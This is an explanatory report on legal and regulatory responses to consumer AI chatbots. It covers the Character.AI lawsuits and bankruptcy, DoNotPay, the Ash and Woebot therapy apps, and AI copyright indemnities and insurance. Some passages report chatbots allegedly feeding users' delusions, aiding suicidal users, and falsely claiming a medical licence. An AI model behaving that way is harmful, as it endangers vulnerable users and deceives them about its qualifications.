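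Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. It offers companion chatbots, which play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character and may talk to the same person for months. Users create most of the characters.

### Why the founders left Google

Shazeer explained the departure in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Character.AI. He said there was "too much brand risk in large companies" to launch anything fun, so he and De Freitas decided to start their own company and "maximally accelerate". They chose companionship, he said, because it was faster to launch. The maker of a chatbot doctor has to be very careful about false information, "but friends you can do really fast", since entertainment is supposed to make things up. He wanted to move immediately,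 "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems."

Shazeer was right about the rules, since medical software may need FDA clearance but no regulator has to clear an entertainment app. However, calling the app entertainment did not determine how people used it. Wang said that its millions of daily users spent an average of two hours a day on it, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the characters acted as young users' therapists and romantic partners.

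Others attribute Google's caution to safety concerns. Futurism cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google refused to release the chatbot for this reason, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Google considered the technology "too dangerous", according to The Record. Google's own explanation was closer to Shazeer's. After ChatGPT came out, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report summarized in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

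The two reasons overlap, because a chatbot that harms someone also harms its maker's reputation. Google had a lot to lose. In February 2023, its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot contained a factual error. Character.AI had no other products to protect, and in March 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion although it had no revenue.

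### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She said his mental health had declined severely soon after he started using the app, and that he had formed a romantic attachment to one of its characters. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbots whose memory builds up "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

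Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. But she held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the defence again later in the case.

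Garcia also wanted the court to treat the app as a product. Under product liability law, an injured person can win compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Courts have usually not applied this rule to words and ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and became critically ill.

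Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's ruling that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore complain that the company had not checked users' ages, but it was harder for her to complain about what a character told her son. This distinction may be hard to apply at trial, because a missing safeguard usually matters only when the chatbot writes something harmful.

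Futurism reports that Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Google had never sold the app, but Garcia argued that it had helped develop the technology.

Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that Conway gave the First Amendment only a cursory analysis, although it had barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. Their comparison with other media is strongest when a family complains about the content of a conversation. One weakness is that a chatbot, unlike a book, can tailor its words to what a particular child has just told it.

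*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits and might give plaintiffs false hope, because winning an early ruling is much easier than winning a trial. Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

### Later lawsuits and the ban on open-ended chat

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. In September 2025 other families filed three more complaints, one over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. One complaint alleges that the makers rated the app as safe for children and "walked away a billion dollars richer", according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

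On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The ban took full effect on November 25, and the company introduced new age checks. No court had ordered these changes. The app had then been open for just over three years, and the company could have imposed the same limit at launch. It would not have lost many users, because only about a tenth of its US accounts belonged to minors.

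In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and the other families. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. No jury decided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

The settlements took months to complete. On July 31, 2026, the companies told judges in Colorado that they had signed agreements in the cases there but still needed court approval because the cases involved minors, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Two weeks later, Gibbs Mura, a plaintiffs' law firm, announced a new suit in California against Character.AI, Google and both founders.

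Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026, the day after news of the settlements broke. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses the company of marketing a dangerous product as harmless entertainment.

### Who gained and who paid

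In August 2024, six months after Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued, Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their staff. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the shares' value at the last funding round. At that rate, the investors who put in $150 million in March 2023 received about $375 million in under a year and a half. The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake.

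Google did not buy the company. Character.AI kept the app, its users and the legal claims arising from them, but lost its founders and stopped building its own models. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, while losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support the business. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) adds that, by the company's own account, it would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. It might therefore have failed without the lawsuits, though perhaps later.

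Smirks and Pangs, a company backed by the investment firm Octave, won the app at an auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and plans to hire most of the staff. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission. The two bids total less than 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

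The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so a buyer would normally not inherit its legal liabilities. A family that the company still owes money would have to share the sale proceeds with other creditors, but families that have not settled can still pursue Google and the founders.

The founders and early investors therefore took their gains before the first lawsuit, while the company they left behind faced the claims and then ran out of money. The January settlements may have changed this, since Google was a party to them, but the amount each defendant paid is not public. Kentucky's suit could also reach the founders' money. It seeks civil penalties and disgorgement, which would require the defendants to hand over their profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States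 to Sue AI Chatbots*.

Google had refused to launch the chatbot, but it later paid billions for the technology of the people who did and became a defendant in the lawsuits against them. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

Users may also lose privacy. In November, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale of the app's data, which they said included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. It can do this only for users it knows to be under 18, so the records may still include teenagers who gave a false age. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December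 7 and 8.

### Why a licence cannot settle these claims

Suno resolved Warner's lawsuit by agreeing to a licence from which both companies now earn money. Character.AI could not make a similar deal with Garcia, because she owned nothing it wanted to use and no later agreement could make up for her son's death.

A record label also expects to deal with AI companies for years, so both sides have a reason to compromise. A family normally negotiates with a chatbot company once. The company can pay to settle that family's lawsuit, but the settlement doesn't give it permission to continue as before, and another family can sue over the same feature.

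Anthropic could settle the claims over 482,460 books together because one price could reasonably apply to all of them. Claims over injuries to children are much harder to combine. Each depends on what a particular child wrote, how the chatbot answered and what else was happening in the child's life, so a judge would be unlikely to certify a class action for damages. Character.AI has to settle case by case, without the statutory damages per work that guide copyright negotiations.

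Some of these differences favour the companies. A film studio suing for copyright infringement can show a judge an AI-generated picture of Darth Vader, but a bereaved parent has to prove that the chatbot was a cause of the death, which a company can dispute by pointing to other troubles in the child's life. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose parents sued the company.

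"Permission first" also means something different for a companion chatbot. Character.AI could have asked Disney for a licence before letting users chat with Disney characters, but that would not have protected children, and the app needed no regulator's approval. The cautious course would have been to test the app with young users under supervision, or to keep them out until it had effective safeguards. Adults would probably have got access just as quickly.

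### New laws and investigations

New York and California responded with laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users at regular intervals that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

California's law took effect in January 2026 and also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Like statutory damages in copyright, this gives a claim a minimum value, but the plaintiff must still show an injury.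 Because the duties to minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, companies may have a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

Both laws set rules in advance and punish companies that break them, but neither requires a company to seek approval before it launches a chatbot. A company can still launch first, though it has a harder time arguing that the law is unsettled.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. Its attention had moved beyond companion chatbots by October 2026, when CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and had demanded documents on safeguards, privacy policies and incidents.

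The FTC later called for testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. If it brought a case, it could seek a model deletion order, though it has never obtained one against a leading language model.

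In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies in a letter sent through the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." In December, 42 attorneys general asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for stronger safeguards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Unlike a family, a state can sue one company after another and use what it learns from each case.

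Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped people who were considering suicide or violence. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that on the same day, a coalition of states told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that any sale must deal with child safety and privacy.

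A state that sues OpenAI for deception can avoid the hardest part of a family's case, which is proving what caused a particular death. The state has to show that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and it may be able to do so from the company's advertising and internal records. The piracy claim similarly let the writers who sued Anthropic avoid the hardest part of their case.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms, and AEI expects more because many law firms now specialise in suicide cases involving AI. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Common rules would keep companies that add safeguards from losing users to companies that have none. They could also help OpenAI in court, because a company that follows official rules can argue that it acted reasonably.

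## DoNotPay, Ash and Woebot: legal advice and therapy

Character.AI's founders chose to build companion chatbots partly because the maker of a chatbot doctor has to worry about it giving false information. Other companies have offered legal advice and therapy, fields in which US states generally let only licensed people practise.

### Licences for people and clearance for software

States license lawyers and therapists one person at a time, after training and exams. In many states, giving legal advice without a licence is a crime, even if the advice is good. Software cannot sit the exam, so a company that wants to sell an automated lawyer usually has nobody to ask for permission. Ross Intelligence avoided this problem because it sold its search engine to lawyers, who remained responsible for what they told their clients.

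Publishers may explain the law to everyone, but choosing a contract clause for a particular customer looks like legal advice. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. Within months, the state legislature legalised such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

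Medical software does have a regulator that can clear it, the FDA, which judges products largely by what their makers claim. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker by an app maker, the FDA's general wellness policy lets makers of low-risk products promise to help with stress, but they no longer qualify if they claim to help treat an anxiety disorder.

Companies choose their words accordingly. ClearHealthCosts (2026) lists apps that offer "personalized behavioral health coaching" or "on-demand emotional support". Frederic Reamer, a professor emeritus of social work who has written a book on AI in therapy, told the site he guesses that lawyers help these companies "walk that fine line".

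### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets. It grew into a subscription service that wrote legal letters and documents, and the company called it "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 Browder announced that the software would advise a defendant in traffic court the following month. The defendant would wear an earpiece and repeat the program's output word for word. He also offered $1 million to any lawyer who would do the same before the US Supreme Court.

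Browder cancelled the plan on January 25, before the hearing. He said that state bar officials had threatened him and that he could face six months in jail, though nobody had filed charges. The threat worked faster than any of the copyright suits against AI companies, probably because a jail sentence would have fallen on Browder himself rather than on his investors.

The FTC's September 2024 case against DoNotPay concerned advertising, not licensing. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. In letters to people who commented on the case, the agency described two other claims as false or misleading: that DoNotPay could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address, and that its general membership included features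 it actually lacked.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC announced the final order on February 11, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025). The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC's case page, the company also may not claim, without evidence, to replace a professional service.

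The $193,000 payment was small for DoNotPay, which investors had valued at $210 million in 2021. It equaled about 5,400 subscription payments, at $36 every two months. Testing the product might have cost even less. If a lawyer had spent an hour on each of 200 sample documents, at $300 an hour, the bill would have been $60,000. But the test might also have shown that DoNotPay could not call its product a lawyer, and that claim may have been worth more to the company than $193,000.

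The order left DoNotPay in business and did not decide whether its software had practised law without a licence. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, had raised that question by suing DoNotPay as an unlicensed competitor, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that it lost any clients or income.

### General chatbots accused of practising law

An opponent in court may find it easier to show a loss. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago over legal help ChatGPT gave a woman who had settled a disability benefits claim against the insurer. Nippon says she used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case, forcing the insurer to answer many meritless filings. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and wants about $10 million, mostly in punitive damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

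OpenAI has never sold ChatGPT as a lawyer, so Nippon lacks the evidence that defeated DoNotPay's defence. OpenAI's usage policies also bar people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Nippon can answer that ChatGPT gives such advice anyway, and that a written rule does little if the product doesn't follow it. OpenAI's better argument may be that the woman made the filings herself, as anyone may do in their own case. A court that accepted Nippon's theory would also have to explain how a chatbot's answer differs from a self-help book's, probably by noting that the chatbot had read the details of her case.

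Pennsylvania made a similar complaint about medicine in 2026, when it sued Character.AI, alleging that the company's chatbot unlawfully presented itself as a licensed medical professional. A false claim to hold a licence is easier to prove than unlicensed practice, since the state needs only the conversation in which the chatbot made the claim.

### Ash's wellness label

Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, launched its chatbot Ash in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy". Pennic (2025) reported in *Slingshot AI Launches Ash* that the company had raised $93 million and tested the app with 50,000 people over 18 months. Slingshot did not seek FDA clearance before the launch.

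Slingshot described Ash differently to different audiences. Its launch release said its clinical team had adapted the model to the "nuances of AI therapy". In slides published by the FDA, Slingshot called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for struggles such as stress and relationships, and asked the agency to apply its general wellness policy. The App Store listing offers users "professional guidance" and then says Ash cannot provide medical advice or diagnosis.

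The slides also contrast Ash with an unnamed chatbot that was not designed for wellbeing. A user says they have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and asks for advice about washing their hands while travelling. The other chatbot suggests packing sanitizer and mapping rest stops, while Ash asks how the user has handled travel before. Practical help with washing can feed the compulsion for some people with OCD, so Ash's answer is probably safer. But an app that adjusts its answer to a psychiatric condition is doing something close to clinical work, whatever its label. The slides help Slingshot show that Ash is careful, but they also make it harder for the company to argue that Ash has nothing to do with treatment.

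Slingshot also published a study, run with researchers at New York University, of 300 people who used Ash for ten weeks. It reported that their depression, anxiety and loneliness fell, but it had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Ash. People often start using such an app when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better ten weeks later anyway. Aguilar (2025), a reporter at the health news site STAT, wrote that the study had landed "with a thud".

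In March 2025, four months before Ash's launch, a team at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of its own generative chatbot, Therabot. Participants with depression reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms, and those with generalised anxiety reported a 31% reduction. Slingshot had the money to test Ash more rigorously with a trial like this, though it would have needed to recruit a comparison group and might have had to delay the launch.

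### State limits on AI therapy

In August 2025, within weeks of Ash's launch, Illinois enacted a law that bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar ban the same year. Utah's milder law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to protect users' information.

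The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, which may encourage companies to change their advertising without changing the product. Reamer, who has served as an expert witness in malpractice and licensing cases, doubts that this would work. He expects states to compare what an app does with their legal definition of psychotherapy, regardless of what the company calls it. Slingshot would have found it particularly hard to rely on the exemption after advertising Ash as designed for therapy.

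Slingshot blocked Ash in Illinois. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that people there who opened the app saw a message urging them to contact their legislators. Slingshot argued that the law had banned Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The complaint is partly fair, because someone in Chicago can still discuss their depression with ChatGPT. But people may trust an app more when its maker says it was built for therapy, which gives a state some reason to regulate such apps first.

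Joe Braidwood, who founded the therapy app Yara AI, said the ban had also made raising money harder (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). He closed the app partly because of the law and partly because he had concluded that AI chatbots were too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems.

### Why Ash left Britain

Ash reached the UK in July 2025 and left in January 2026. Aguilar (2026) reported in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that Slingshot told users it was worried about breaching regulations. He wrote that British rules leave little room for a company to avoid device regulation by calling its app a wellness product.

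The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published guidance on digital mental health tools in February 2025, five months before Ash arrived. pharmaphorum's *Digital mental health technologies and the changing face of regulation* explains that a tool's regulatory status depends on both its intended purpose and its functionality. A company can change a tool's intended purpose with new marketing, but it has to change the software to alter the functionality.

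Slingshot's chief executive told users that "there isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health, a professional group, says that the company spent months talking to regulators before it withdrew and that no safety failure prompted the decision. Still, the guidance was public before the launch, and Slingshot could have applied for certification as a medical device. It had no regulatory pathway for offering an app that acts much like a therapist without that certification.

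Coder's slides also include Slingshot's own survey of its users after the withdrawal, in which about 27% had turned to general-purpose AI and 26% had stopped using any support. If that is right, the rules moved some people from a specialised chatbot to one with fewer safeguards. However, the survey comes from the company that had to leave, and it does not show whether the people who stopped became worse off.

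OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT Health, which openly handles medical information and gives advice based on patients' records. When it launched the service, it excluded the UK and the EU until it had worked through extra compliance measures, according to Pye (2026) in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*. People there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT health questions.

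### Woebot's eight years

Woebot's developers put much more effort into gathering evidence than Ash's did. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches them to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Writers had scripted its replies, so unlike a generative chatbot it could not invent advice. In an early trial, researchers randomly assigned 70 students to use Woebot or read an e-book about depression, and after two weeks the Woebot group reported less depression. *The Woebot Obituary*, an unsigned blog post, says the company raised $124 million.

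In 2021 the FDA designated WB001, Woebot's eight-week treatment for postpartum depression, a "breakthrough device", according to HLTH (2025). The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product. Four years later, Woebot still had no marketing authorisation. It closed its main app on June 30, 2025, a few weeks before Ash's public launch.

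*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy blamed Woebot's shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, which had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. By 2025 users could get more fluent conversation from ChatGPT. Woebot could not easily match it without using a language model, and the FDA had not yet given developers guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to build a different product that would fall outside FDA regulation.

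Woebot offered an uncleared app to the public while it sought FDA authorisation for a treatment. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* carries a notice that the FDA had not evaluated or cleared the app's versions for adults, adolescents and new mothers. The FDA did not order Woebot to close either. The company bore the costs of seeking authorisation without getting the commercial benefits, such as insurers' willingness to pay for an authorised treatment.

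Even clearance may not have been enough. Pear Therapeutics won FDA authorisation for apps that treated addiction and insomnia, but too few insurers paid for them, and the company went bankrupt in April 2023.

Limbic, a London company, had better results with a narrower product. In January 2023 it obtained a UK medical device certificate for Limbic Access, a chatbot that assesses people who refer themselves for therapy and passes the results to clinicians. Bdaily's *Health tech startup achieves world-first certification for AI mental health chatbot* (2023) reported that the chatbot predicted mental health disorders with 93% accuracy. Limbic had a buyer in the National Health Service, which could pay for shorter assessments. A human therapist still provided the treatment, whereas Woebot was seeking authorisation for software that provided the treatment itself.

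### The FDA and generative therapy

According to Moen, the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition. The psychiatric apps the FDA has cleared are not conversational AI. The most recent on Moen's list, Motivista, treats some symptoms of schizophrenia alongside care from a clinician.

The FDA has meanwhile relaxed its rules for low-risk products. It revised its general wellness policy in January 2026, the same month that then-commissioner Marty Makary said the agency needed to "get out of the way as a regulator", according to Coder's slides. Ash was still available in the US that August.

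On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. It proposed judging each device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. An app that suggests questions for a therapist to ask would rank low on both, while an agent that changed a patient's antidepressant dose by itself would rank high. A chatbot that talks to depressed people at night with no clinician present is harder to place, because most of its mistakes would be trivial but a few could be fatal.

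The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures but wants the agency to refine them, and warns that poorly calibrated rules could discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments. A discussion paper is not binding, so companies still lack the testing guidance that Darcy wanted.

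### Trials under agreed terms

A company can now offer some uncleared mental health software to patients with the FDA's agreement. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the agency may choose not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while a company collects data on its device's performance. The pilot covers four groups of conditions, including depression and anxiety, and the FDA (2026) plans to admit about ten companies to each. According to JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*, participants must share their data with the agency and later submit a marketing application.

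MedTech Dive reports that Limbic joined the FDA's digital device pilot in August 2026 with Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers CBT to Medicare patients by telephone under a clinician's oversight. SonderMind joined with a smartphone app that adults with moderate depression or anxiety will use alongside therapy or medication, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Patients must learn that the device is part of the pilot and then give what Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* calls "enhanced consent".

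TEMPO removes the cost that Darcy complained about, at least until a company applies for authorisation. It came too late for Woebot, since the FDA began taking statements of interest in January 2026, six months after the app closed. It would not suit the current version of Ash, because participants must intend their devices for clinician-supervised treatment. The data from TEMPO may also have the same weakness as Slingshot's study. If everyone in a programme receives the AI calls, the FDA will need a comparison group of similar patients to find out whether the calls helped.

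Utah has gone further. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree to relax state rules for a company that accepts conditions and reports its results. One of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's decision. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software works alone.

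Utah's Supreme Court has run a similar scheme for legal services since 2020. Companies that are not law firms can apply to offer these services, including through software, and must report data that would reveal harm to customers. DoNotPay could have applied to test its robot lawyer there, although approval would not have covered a courtroom in another state. Utah's health agreements are limited in a similar way, because the state can waive its own rules but not the FDA's.

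## Indemnities and insurance: who else carries the risk

The companies in the previous sections built the AI tools that got them into trouble, but a rightsholder can also sue a business that only uses such a tool. Suppose a garden centre asks Trellis's chatbot for an article about pruning roses to print in its spring catalogue, and the chatbot repeats four paragraphs from the magazine on which Trellis trained it. The garden centre infringes the magazine's copyright by printing them, even if nobody there has ever read the magazine. It is still liable if it had no reason to suspect that it was infringing, but a judge can then reduce statutory damages to $200 per work.

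Rightsholders have mostly preferred to sue developers, because developers have more money than users and one suit can cover thousands of works. Insurance Journal (2023) noted that lawsuits over generative AI had generally targeted the companies that own the systems, and the copyright owners in the cases described so far also sued developers. Rightsholders could start suing users more often if developers persuade judges that users are responsible for what they generate. Midjourney is already using the Supreme Court's Cox ruling to resist a claim over its users' pictures. If it wins, a studio that objects to an advertisement containing Darth Vader will have more reason to sue the advertiser.

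### What the suppliers promise

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to pay a customer's legal losses. Adobe offered one for Firefly in 2023, and Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI made similar offers that year, as Proskauer's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content* recounts. Anthropic now offers one too.

These promises are for business customers. Proskauer noted that OpenAI's original offer left out people using the free and Plus versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, cover companies that build on its models and organisations on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, but the clause does not mention the Business plan. According to Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2023), customers had to sign a new contract to get Adobe's indemnity when it was introduced. A freelance illustrator with a personal subscription therefore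 usually has no protection.

A customer might face a claim about how the supplier trained the model or about what the model produced. Google Cloud and Anthropic cover both kinds of claim. Customers are more likely to need cover for output, because they did not copy the training data. If copyright owners sue a customer over the output of Microsoft's Copilot assistants or its Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft promises to defend the customer and pay any judgment.

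Adobe's *PSLT* (2024), the terms for one of its Firefly products, covers claims over patents, copyright, trademarks, privacy and publicity (a person's control over commercial use of their identity), which is an unusually wide range. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude trademark claims over output used in business. If a generated picture of a runner includes something very like Nike's logo, a shoe shop that advertises with it would have a better chance of help from Adobe.

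Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* normally limit its liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the limit does not apply to the indemnity. Anthropic could therefore in principle cover a $150,000 judgment against a garden centre that pays it $5,000 a year. In exchange, Anthropic chooses the lawyers and decides whether to settle, though the customer can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing. The indemnity covers a judgment or settlement owed to the magazine, but not the cost of reprinting the catalogue or the sales lost while it was unavailable.

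### Conditions that void an indemnity

Most businesses edit what a chatbot writes, and they may lose their protection by doing so. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Suppose the garden centre had used ChatGPT Enterprise, cut the article from 600 words to 400 and sent it to the printer. Read literally, the exclusion would end its cover, even though the copied paragraphs came straight from ChatGPT.

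Anthropic's wording is better for the customer. It excludes a claim only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the customer's changes, so cutting other paragraphs should not affect coverage. Google's clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, covers only "unmodified" output. Adobe uses the "to the extent" wording but excludes claims arising from the context in which a customer uses a picture and from changes made with Adobe's own software, such as Photoshop.

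OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also exclude customers who knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. An advertiser who asks for Pikachu by name can hardly claim not to have known this. The indemnities therefore offer little protection to people who want famous characters, the users who made Sora 2 popular.

A customer can end up paying the supplier's costs. If the garden centre pastes the magazine's article into Claude and asks for a new version, Anthropic does not have to defend the garden centre. If the magazine then sues Anthropic over that article, the garden centre must defend Anthropic. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed and this cost the company money, it would collect that money from them.

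Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the most practical conditions, which apply to businesses that build their own products on its configurable AI services. These businesses must give the model standing instructions to avoid copyright infringement, test whether their product reproduces other people's material, and keep a report of the results. If their product generates text, they must also keep Microsoft's filter for protected text switched on. If they are sued, they must show Microsoft that they did all this. Companies that use ready-made Copilots with fixed safety systems are exempt.

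Berry (2025), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, thought few customers would meet the conditions. The instructions and filters take little work, so most would probably lack the test report. A bank with a compliance department could produce one, but a garden centre that built a chatbot over a weekend probably could not.

Indemnities often exclude new features, so customers carry more of the risk where a supplier has had the least time to find problems. OpenAI excludes previews, betas and its tool for creating synthetic voices from text prompts. Adobe (2024) excludes beta features and tools that run on other companies' models. A designer who switches from Adobe's model to Google's inside the Firefly app would therefore lose Adobe's indemnity, perhaps without noticing.

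Outsiders may learn little about how strictly suppliers apply these exclusions. A supplier that settles a customer's case has little reason to publicise it, and Anthropic's terms send most customer disputes to arbitration, which is usually private.

### Insurers' exclusions

A business without an indemnity might expect its ordinary insurance to pay. Many US companies buy commercial general liability cover, which pays, for instance, if a customer slips on a wet floor. The standard policy also covers copyright infringement in the company's advertisements, so the garden centre might have been able to claim for its catalogue.

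In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from their policies. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* quotes Berkley's proposal to exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims over generative AI to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

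In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording that insurers can add to their policies, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), a one-page form, removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which the garden centre would need. The third applies to products and completed work.

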